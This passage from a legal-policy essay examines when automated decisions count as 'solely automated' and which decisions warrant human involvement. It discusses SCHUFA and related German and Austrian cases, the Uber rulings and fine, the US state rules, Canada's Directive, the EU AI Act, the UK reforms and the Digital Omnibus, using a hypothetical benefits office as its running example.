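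The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if they can take part in proceedings as responsible equals. Huq does not find this compelling as a general matter, but admits that he lacks a full theory of the state's legitimacy with which to refute it. For someone who accepts Allan's view, evidence about error rates will not settle whether there should be a right to a human decision.

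### Vos on decisions that require empathy

A right to a human decision is also worth little if the human has no practical choice but to agree. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, relayed this concern in an Oxford lecture, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024). It came from Marc Clément, who presides over a chamber at the administrative tribunal in Lyon. Clément accepted that governments would use AI but thought they could easily get around the French and European restrictions. A machine can make the calculations and "advise" an official, who then signs a long schedule of decisions. There may be thousands or millions of these decisions, on matters such as pensions, benefits and immigration, and no government will pay people to check them all.

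Vos expects the pressure to grow as the software improves. If a program can write a judgment in minutes and a judge would need days to verify it, the judge may have to accept it. A stricter version of Article 22 would not prevent this, because a human could still approve the list. He also does not think requiring consent would help, because people would give it as routinely as they accept website cookies.

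He suggested, as a possible starting point for debate, a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. Removing a child from its parents and switching off life support would be clear examples. At the other end of the spectrum, he thinks people may be fairly relaxed about letting machines make mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or benefit.

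Vos conceded that it would be hard to say which decisions require empathy. His treatment of benefits shows why, since one claim can require both a mechanical calculation of the weekly payment and a judgment about whether pain prevents someone from working. The right would also need to ensure enough time for the human consideration to be "material", or Clément's objection would apply.

Some people may not want the protection. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given at Durham, Vos (2025) withdrew his earlier suggestion that people would never accept machine decisions about custody or the end of a life, since some might prefer to take the emotion out of them. By August 2026 he was distinguishing between machine decisions that the parties choose and those that a court imposes, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026).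 The distinction works best when everyone affected can choose freely. But two parents may disagree about whether to use the machine, and a benefits applicant who faces a year's wait for a human officer has little real choice.

### Before the decision or afterwards

The argument from discretion supports involving a human before the decision where the law leaves room for judgment and a mistake would do harm before anyone could correct it. Review on request would miss a claimant who did not realise that an officer could have considered her unusual circumstances. The argument from reasons also supports involving a human beforehand, but only for evaluative questions such as whether someone is fit to work. The reasons a reviewer forms months later cannot be the reasons for which the office withheld the money in the meantime.

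The argument from dignity usually supports only a right to human review after the decision, if the applicant asks for it. Review on request gives applicants a person who will listen, without forcing an interview on those who prefer software. The exceptions are decisions such as taking a child into care or finding someone guilty of fraud, where a hearing afterwards may come too late to undo the harm.

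Accountability requires someone with control over the system to answer for it and be able to correct mistakes. That does not require a human to consider each case, so accountability does not support a right to a human decision. Accuracy does not support a general right either, because the effect of a human check on errors varies with the person, the software and the task.

A benefits officer would therefore have to judge a disputed disability before the office refused the claim, and would need enough time to read the whole file. The office could let software refuse an applicant whose income exceeded a fixed limit, as long as she could have a person review the decision if the income figure was wrong.

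## When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an obvious way for an institution to avoid it is to have an employee sign whatever the software proposes.

Courts can examine the employee's work and disregard a signature that involved no judgment. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Courts can also treat the software's output as the decision if people nearly always follow it. The Court of Justice of the EU did this in the SCHUFA case in December 2023.

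### What a signature changes

Read literally, "solely" means no human takes part, so a human signature is enough to take a decision outside Article 22. This reading had some support. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, under the 1995 directive, that credit scoring led to an automated decision only if the lender acted on the score without examining the application further. Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies generally believed until 2023 that they could avoid the rule by adding a person at the last step.

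Europe's data protection authorities took a stricter view in guidelines they adopted in 2017. They said an organisation could not avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result. The UK has since put a similar test, "meaningful human involvement", into statute. But an applicant will struggle to prove that an employee exercised no judgment when the file shows only a name and a date.

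### The SCHUFA judgment

The German credit agency SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely that person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

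OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in 2018. The authority rejected her complaint, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The case was difficult because it involved three parties. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score but argued that it had made no decision, while the lender that made the decision would not normally know how the score was calculated. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company could be made to give OQ a useful explanation.

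In the judgment reprinted by Noguera, the Court of Justice started with the wording of Article 22, which requires a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court considered this broad enough to include a score. The score also met the "solely" requirement because SCHUFA calculated it automatically. On effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

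The Court reasoned that if calculating a score counted only as preparation, credit agencies could avoid the conditions in Article 22 even though their scores largely determined who got a loan. People would also lose their right to information about the logic behind the score, because the agency would not have to provide it and the lender would not have it.

The Court also read Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought only a German statute on scoring could provide one. It doubted the statute was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition if the statute was incompatible with EU law.

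The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person nominally sign off on a decision, but the Court did not decide how much a human must do. Noguera describes a bank employee making the final decision on the loan, and the Court did not ask how carefully that employee worked. It found that the automated decision was made at SCHUFA and considered the bank's conduct only to show that the score had serious effects. The score could therefore still fall under Article 22 even if the bank employee was conscientious.

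The Court also set no threshold for "draws strongly". The phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question, which the Court answered on the facts it was given. A score that determines the outcome of almost every application qualifies, but the Court did not say whether one that lenders follow 70% of the time would.

### How German courts tested a lender's reliance

OQ eventually won in Wiesbaden in November 2025. The regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that the court considered her entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the score. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Hesse authority could choose which measures to take against SCHUFA but had to intervene.

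Other claimants sued SCHUFA directly and had to show that a lender had drawn strongly on their scores, usually without access to the lender's files. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes German courts' disagreement over what evidence was enough. The regional court in Leipzig thought it was enough to show an abstract risk that the score would determine a decision. The Bamberg court relied on letters from banks and the commercial use of the score, and awarded €1,000 in damages. The Bayreuth court awarded €3,000 for several violations. Its decision, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), held that a company that pays for a score can be presumed to rely on it unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

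Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the particular decision. The possibility that it had influenced the decision was not enough, according to the headnotes to OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). These courts also pointed to rules that require lenders to consider income and assets. However, these rules don't prove that a lender did so, since a bank that rejects every applicant below a certain score may never consider their income.

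The Federal Court of Justice ruled on this dispute on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and the higher regional court in Dresden had ruled that SCHUFA must disclose how it weighted the factors. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reported that the Federal Court set those rulings aside because nobody had established whether the claimants had suffered a disadvantage. The court agreed that SCHUFA's explanations had been inadequate, but Dresden must now determine whether the claimants were entitled to better explanations.

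The court made the disadvantage easier to prove. If a company refuses a customer a contract soon after receiving her score from SCHUFA, judges will presume that the refusal depended significantly on the score. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), so a refusal does not automatically entitle the customer to an explanation.

This is a sensible rule for someone with a refusal letter, since she can obtain the date of the score but not the bank's internal procedures. It doesn't help someone who wants to understand a bad score before applying for a flat. Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb said in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that requiring people to have suffered a disadvantage first would gradually hollow out the right to information. Hubrig (2026) makes a similar complaint in her title, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency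 only once it hurts"). She warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing its old scoring model.

A German statute due to take effect on 20 November 2026 addresses part of this criticism. Reuters reports that the statute requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations clearly, whether or not anyone has refused the person scored a contract. The case law will still matter for scores the statute does not cover and for claims that a score should never have been calculated automatically.

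### Austrian cases on scores and refusals

Within two weeks of the SCHUFA judgment, Austria had to apply it to a public authority. The country's employment service, the AMS, had developed a model that sorted jobseekers into high, medium and low groups by their estimated chances of finding work. The group affected the support a jobseeker would be offered, although a counsellor could change the group. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and a lower court lifted the ban because counsellors had the final say.

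On 21 December 2023 Austria's highest administrative court set that judgment aside. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) later summarised its ruling as holding that profiling is itself an automated decision when it decisively guides a later decision that significantly affects the person. The lower court therefore had to find out how far counsellors really relied on the model, since their formal power to disagree with it was not enough.

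This is the European case closest to the benefits office. The AMS both calculated the score and made the decision, so it could not claim, as a bank might, that it lacked the information to explain the score. But the risk that a counsellor would simply confirm the result was the same as in a bank, and the court extended SCHUFA to cover this situation.

In a 2025 case, no human was involved in the decision. A man used an agent to apply online for an energy contract. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his creditworthiness. The energy company had obtained a score of 403 from the credit agency KSV1870. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, that score meant a 3.53% probability of default within 12 months, so by the model's estimate he was overwhelmingly likely to pay.

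KSV1870 argued that its score was only a recommendation and that the energy company alone had decided. The data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), disagreed. It found that no person could have checked the documents, queried the database, reached a decision and written the message within a minute. It ruled that KSV1870 had violated Article 22 and barred it from calculating scores about the man for use in automated decisions unless he consented.

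The same authority rejected the man's Article 22 complaint against the energy company, accepting that the automated refusal was necessary for entering into a contract. The company had said it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not possibly have people assess them all. That is debatable, since at five minutes each, 10,000 applications would take about 833 hours, the work of roughly five full-time employees. The outcome shows that treating a score as a decision can make the score unlawful without making the refusal based on it unlawful.

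In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled that a man's right to an explanation required an actual decision about him. A mail-order company had requested his score from a credit agency in 2019. The lower court found that such a company might automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was poor, but did not establish whether this one had refused the man anything. In its appeal, the credit agency mocked the idea that it might have contributed to a decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". The judges accepted this objection and annulled the lower court's ruling.

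German and Austrian law agree that calculating a score is not always a decision. The German presumption makes it easier for claimants to prove the link between the score and the refusal, provided that a company turned them down. Someone refused by the benefits office would have little difficulty proving this link under either approach, because the refusal and the recommendation are in the same file.

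### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal focused on the human role in the decision. In the main case, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. The company said its software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees in Kraków then investigated. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The Court of Appeal treated the deactivations as solely automated because it considered the employees' involvement little more than a symbolic act. Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing before deactivating their accounts.

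In companion judgments on access to data, the court also found automated decisions in the systems that Uber and Ola used to manage drivers' work. At Ola, these included using fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate trips. A driver may never notice such a decision, since drivers aren't notified when a trip goes to someone else.

The Kraków ruling effectively required Uber to prove that its employees had exercised judgment. This is fair, because only Uber had their work records, instructions and training materials. But a company can then lose because of poor records even if its staff were careful. A court that followed this approach in the benefits office's case would require the office to provide more evidence than the officer's signature.

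### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where 171 drivers had reported their experiences to a human rights organisation, but the Dutch authority acted as lead regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to PPC Land (2026), Uber's systems monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings and automatically deactivated accounts when they detected possible fraud or persistently low ratings. The regulator found that no human had assessed the deactivations before drivers lost access to their income. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

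Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The suspensions for suspected fraud were temporary, but the regulator said that computers had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also told Sterling that temporary suspensions were usually brief and that its policies included human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension. Whether a person approved the permanent deactivations is a question of fact, and after the Amsterdam judgment Uber may have to show what that person did. Uber defends the temporary suspensions mainly by arguing that they were not serious enough for the law to apply. A later review may end a suspension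 sooner, but it does not make the original suspension a human decision.

Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum is 4%.

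Uber told Sterling on the day of publication that it would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has. The fine is therefore not final. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the conduct. Uber is also contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024, so it may be a long time before a court decides who, if anyone, reviewed the permanent deactivations.

### The wording in California and Colorado

Regulations from California's privacy agency define automated decision-making technology as technology that uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

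An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by providing a score that a manager used as a key factor. The agency dropped this wording before it adopted the rules in 2025. A lender can now rely heavily on a score and remain outside the definition if an employee properly analyses each application. Businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, must comply with the rules from January 2027.

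Colorado chose a much wider test in its 2024 AI Act, which covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor counted as substantial if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The Act could therefore cover a system even when a human did most of the work. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to reconsider it, so the 2024 wording may no longer apply.

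### The benefits office under each test

California's regulations bind businesses, not public agencies, but the benefits office is still a useful example for comparing the tests. Suppose the office handles its 200 weekly recommendations in one of three ways. The officer might sign the list without opening a file. She might spend 11 minutes on each file and confirm 198 refusals. Or the office might hire five more officers, allowing an hour for each file, and the team might reject 60 of the recommendations. The table shows whether the refusals would fall within the relevant law under each test.

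| Test | Signs the unopened list | 11 minutes a file, 198 confirmed | An hour a file, 140 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of "solely" | No | No | No |
| SCHUFA: "draws strongly" | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Amsterdam: more than a symbolic act | Yes | Depends on her expertise and whether she heard the applicants | Probably not |
| California: "substantially replace" | Yes | Probably not, if she analyses the file | No |
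| Colorado (2024): "substantial factor" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column produces the most disagreement. An agreement rate of 99% resembles the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, and if a German-style presumption applied, the office would have to show that the recommendation had not decided the matter. But she could also agree that often after reviewing each file carefully. To test how far she relies on the software, the office could hide its recommendation in a random sample of 50 files until she had recorded her own view. If her view matched the recommendation in 49 of them, her agreement would look much less like deference.

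Without such evidence, a test based on agreement can discourage the use of good software. As a model becomes more accurate, a competent officer will agree with it more often, so its output will look more like the real decision. An office could also lower the agreement rate by telling officers to overturn a few recommendations each week, which would protect the office without helping anyone who has a good claim.

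California's test avoids this problem because it depends on what the officer does with the file, regardless of how often she agrees. Its weakness is that a manager can instruct her in writing to "analyse" every file and then give her 11 minutes for each. The Amsterdam court's questions about qualifications and hearings would help expose that arrangement, though the court did not say how long a review should take.

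Colorado's test is the easiest to apply, because the recommendation could alter the outcome in all three versions. The test can be this broad because its consequences are milder. The 2024 Act mainly required notice, reasons for an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct data and appeal. If the EU combined Article 22's prohibition with Colorado's test, the office would need legislation authorising its decisions even if its officers spent an hour on every file and rejected 60 recommendations a week.

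## Which decisions are serious enough to need a human

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that software makes alone, but only if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit claim easily meets this test, while choosing which shoes to advertise to her usually does not. Canada's federal government instead grades each system by its likely impact, and the EU's AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk.

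Laws also differ in what they require once a decision is serious enough. Under Article 22, an organisation can leave the decision to software only if one of three exceptions applies. In Canada, an official must make the final decision. In the UK, software may usually decide, as long as the person affected can challenge the result.

### Legal effects and effects of similar weight

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. In their 2017 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities gave the examples of cancelling a contract, refusing a social benefit that the law grants, and denying someone citizenship or entry to a country. Dismissing an employee also has a legal effect because it ends an employment contract.

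A refused loan, by contrast, leaves the applicant's legal rights unchanged, because nobody has a legal right to borrow from a particular bank. It counts because of its practical effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with sufficiently serious effects, along with online recruitment that involves no human.

For other cases, the guidelines suggest asking whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about health care, university admission and jobs are likely to qualify. The authorities admitted that it was hard to say precisely where the threshold lies.

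The same decision can also affect two people very differently. Suppose a credit card company cuts two customers' limits from €1,000 to €500. One has savings and does not notice, but the other uses the card to buy food in the last week of the month. Under the guidelines, a decision with little impact on most people may be significant for vulnerable ones. A company usually cannot tell in advance which customers these are, so it would be safer to treat all such cuts as significant.

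### Advertisements, prices and suspensions

Targeted advertising is the standard borderline case. According to the guidelines, it does not usually have a significant effect, as with an advertisement for a fashion retailer aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels area. The effect may be significant if the advertiser tracks people across websites or exploits a known weakness. Someone in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may take one out and fall further into debt. The advertiser has then used their data to steer them towards a harmful choice, even though it has not refused them anything.

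California's privacy regulations take a simpler approach and expressly exclude advertising from the significant decisions they cover. This gives businesses certainty, but a person who sees the loan advertisements has to rely on other laws.

The guidelines also treat a personalised price as potentially significant if it is high enough to bar someone from a product or service, though they do not set a figure. If an insurer's software quotes one driver €900 and another €4,000 for the same cover, and the second driver cannot pay €4,000, the offer has the same effect as a refusal.

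In the dispute over its €825 million fine, Uber argues that its automated suspensions for suspected fraud were too brief to count as significant. But a driver who earns €150 a day and misses three days' work loses €450, which may be his rent for the week. Uber can cite the word "prolonged" in the guidelines, but the driver can cite their reference to a person's circumstances. A court could reasonably decide that any interruption of someone's main income is significant, because the driver does not know at the start how long it will last.

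Small decisions can also add up. Suppose a driver could expect 20 trips a day worth €12 each, but the software gives him 16. No single allocation costs him more than €12, but over 250 working days he loses €12,000.

Dutch courts disagreed about this kind of decision. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22. On the same day it took a stricter view of Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay, because these affected what the company owed drivers under their contracts. In 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling on this point, holding that the way trips were allocated did affect drivers significantly. This is the better approach for a system that makes the same kind of decision about the same person all day, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by dividing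 one serious decision into many small ones.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. A department therefore cannot avoid the Directive by having an official sign whatever the software recommends.

Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is an online questionnaire of about 100 questions on matters such as the system's design, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a percentage, which places the system at one of four levels:

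- At Level I (up to 25%), the effects are reversible and brief.
- At Level II (26–50%), they are likely to be reversible and short-term.
- At Level III (51–75%), they are difficult to reverse and ongoing.
- At Level IV (above 75%), they are irreversible and perpetual.

Software may make the decision at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Other requirements, such as expert review of the system and senior approval, also become stricter as the level rises. A Level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the Directive.

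Canada's emphasis on reversibility makes sense. If software wrongly delays a parking permit by a day, a later correction repairs nearly all the harm, but a correction does much less for someone the government has already deported.

How a department designs a system can change the system's level. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications and assessed it at Level II. The model can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, but only an officer can refuse an application. This resembles the compromise for the electricity grant, in which software pays the simple claims and officers look at the rest.

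A less attractive feature of the scoring is that a department can lower its impact score by taking steps to reduce risk, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If its answers about these steps earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. Suppose the benefits office were a Canadian federal department and its scoring model received 55%. The model would be at Level III, and an officer would have to make every final decision. The deduction would lower the score to about 47%, which is Level II, and the office could let the software refuse people by itself. Good testing may well reduce the number of wrong refusals, but the levels are meant to measure how easily an applicant can reverse one, and testing does not change that.

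Departments also grade their own systems, and they have a reason to prefer a low score. The Directive requires them to publish the results, which provides some protection because outsiders can question the answers. But the Directive is an internal government policy. It does not bind provinces or private companies, and it does not give an applicant a free-standing right to sue a department for choosing the wrong level.

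### The uses listed in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what they are for. Its two groups are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A supplier can usually tell whether a use is listed without estimating how badly a mistake would hurt a particular person.

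The list and the effects test in Article 22 agree on the central cases but often diverge elsewhere.

| Decision | Serious enough for Article 22? | On the AI Act's high-risk list? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a welfare benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing a consumer loan on a credit score | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissing an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing someone's income tax | Yes | No |
| Quoting a very high price for car insurance | Possibly | No |
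| Choosing who sees a job advertisement | Possibly | Yes |
| Choosing who sees a fashion advertisement | Usually not | No |

The insurance row shows that a list can leave out harmful uses. Annex III includes pricing for life and health insurance but omits car insurance, although a driver who needs a car for work may suffer more from a high premium than from an expensive life policy. The Commission can add uses that meet the Act's criteria, but until it does, the high-risk duties don't apply to them.

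The Act also covers only AI, whereas Article 22 has no such limit. A program that follows rules written entirely by people is generally outside the Act, even one that refuses thousands of benefit claims.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can still avoid the high-risk category if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier makes this judgment first and must document it, but the authorities can disagree.

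In the benefits office, a program that sorts incoming letters into medical evidence, bank statements and complaints would probably qualify for the exception, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A summariser is a harder case. Its supplier could describe it as preparatory, but the Act's preamble limits the exception to systems that have no impact on the substance of a decision. A summariser that left out a medical letter would fail that test.

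The scoring model cannot qualify for the exception, because Article 6(3) makes any listed system high-risk if it profiles people, and estimating whether someone is ineligible is profiling. This is true however carefully the officer considers the score. The summariser could lose the exception for the same reason if it went beyond the documents and assessed whether the claimant seemed fit to work.

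The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, and its 2026 guidelines are still a draft. Suppliers of tools like the summariser would benefit most from a final version.

They also have more time to prepare. The high-risk duties for uses in Annex III were originally due to apply in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to national authorities that were not ready. The benefits office could have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. In the meantime, an applicant who is refused can still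 rely on Article 22 if the software made the decision.

When the duties do apply, they will not generally require a human to make the decision. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, but a benefits office could still let it process claims while someone monitors it. Under Canada's rule, an officer must make the decision at Level III. The Act comes closest to that requirement when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

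### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the European default but kept its threshold, so a significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect. The new Articles 22A to 22D came into force on 5 February 2026.

A warehouse company might want software to dismiss workers who pack too slowly. In the EU, it would need an exception, because the Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition. Few national laws would authorise the practice, and consent is doubtful because a worker who fears for her job cannot easily refuse. The company would have to argue that automated dismissal is necessary for performing the employment contract, which is difficult when managers dismiss people every day.

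A British warehouse does not need any of these exceptions and can rely on an ordinary ground for using personal data, such as its own legitimate interests. Data protection law no longer requires a person to be involved before the worker loses her job, but the warehouse must tell her about the decision, let her respond and have a person reconsider the dismissal if she asks. Employment law may still make the dismissal unfair.

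The British rules are stricter in two situations. To automate a significant decision that relies even partly on sensitive data, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. A disability benefit claim would normally be covered because the file contains health data. Organisations also cannot automate a significant decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground that spares them from weighing their purpose against the person's interests.

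Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations that define meaningful human involvement, and also regulations declaring that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. A minister could use the second power to settle whether a three-day suspension counts, which would help drivers and platforms plan. If the minister declared that it does not count, drivers would lose their right under these articles to human intervention in those suspensions. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but it cannot amend them line by line as it could a bill.

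### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have moved the EU some way towards the British model. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identifies two changes. Article 22 would set out when automated decisions are permitted, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. An organisation could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

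AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban. This fairly describes the tone, but the first change would have had less effect than it seems. The Commission's text kept the same three exceptions and allowed automated decisions "only where" one of them applied, which covers the same cases as a ban with those exceptions. The wording could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions for a permission more broadly.

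The second change would matter more in practice. Under the 2017 guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if the organisation could use another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. The guidelines accept that human involvement may be impractical when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications, but a small lender with 20 loan applications a day would struggle to show that it needed software to decide them. Under the Commission's version, it would not have mattered whether a human could decide them. The lender would only have had to choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods, according to the recital reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

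That document, the first Council draft, is dated 20 February 2026. It reproduced the Commission's recital but marked it as deleted, and EDRi recorded that the draft also removed the amendment to Article 22 itself. For two months, the member states appeared to want to leave Article 22 unchanged.

The amendment returned in April in a reduced form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note by the Council's presidency, attributed the reduction to requests from several national delegations. The new draft kept both the prohibition, with its limited exceptions, and the person's right, but its recital adopted the Commission's point about contracts. The member states had therefore rejected the structural change but accepted the change on contracts, which has more practical effect.

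The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also kept the existing safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent. The next draft left this part unchanged, as a Council note of 11 June confirms.

Agreement on the whole package took longer. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that ambassadors were due to approve a negotiating position before the summer, but the item came off their agenda and passed to the Irish presidency. The Council agreed its position on 21 October.

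The mandate probably keeps the June wording on automated decisions, although neither the summary by the Society for Computers & Law nor the German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* mentions Article 22. This omission doesn't mean the Council dropped the amendment, because the presidency's list of simplification measures in June also left it out while the draft still contained it. According to the German report, the data protection terms broadly match a compromise that was already circulating in early October.

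Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Members tabled 1,840 amendments to the package, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026), and the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027. According to the privacy organisation noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, centre-left members have defended the current ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These leanings concern the whole package, so they are weak evidence of how Parliament would vote on Article 22.

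If the Council's approach becomes law, it will mainly help companies that make contracts with the public. The Austrian energy company that rejected a customer within a minute would no longer need to argue that 10,000 applications a month were too many for its staff. The change would not help the benefits office, because it cannot use the contract exception.

### Dismissal as a special case

Some legislators no longer rely on a general threshold for decisions that take away people's work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app or website. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees.

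This rule removes two arguments a platform could use under Article 22. The directive names suspensions explicitly, so the platform cannot argue that a suspension was too short to matter. It also makes no exception for contract or consent. A driver may still have to prove that no human really made the decision, and the directive does not set a minimum time for considering it.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Because a directive is addressed to governments, a driver generally cannot enforce it directly against a private platform if her country misses the deadline.

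The strongest practical objection concerns emergencies. If software detects at 2 a.m. that a stranger is using a driver's account, passengers may be safer if it blocks the account at once. If a human must decide, the platform has to keep someone on duty, and the account may stay open until that person acts. Large platforms can afford night staff, but the cost may be considerable for a small one. A narrow exception for immediate danger, followed by a prompt human decision, would have been defensible.

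California has taken a similar approach to employers. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that the bill's notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to harmless tools. In September 2026 the state adopted a law aimed at firing by AI alone. If such a law permits dismissal whenever a manager takes some part, it is narrower than the European directive, and its value depends on how much the manager has to do.

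There are good reasons to treat dismissal separately. A worker usually loses her main income at once, and she may have to explain the dismissal to her next employer even if the company later withdraws it. Having a human decide also takes little time. If a company with 1,000 employees dismisses 50 people a year and a manager spends two hours on each case, the total is 100 hours a year. A lender that receives 10,000 applications a month would need far more time to have a human decide each one.

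A list that covers only decisions made in employment also leaves out decisions that may be more serious than dismissal. A family that loses its only benefit payment may be worse off than a driver who is dismissed by one platform and still works for another, yet neither the directive nor an employment statute protects the family.

### Whether prohibition should be the default

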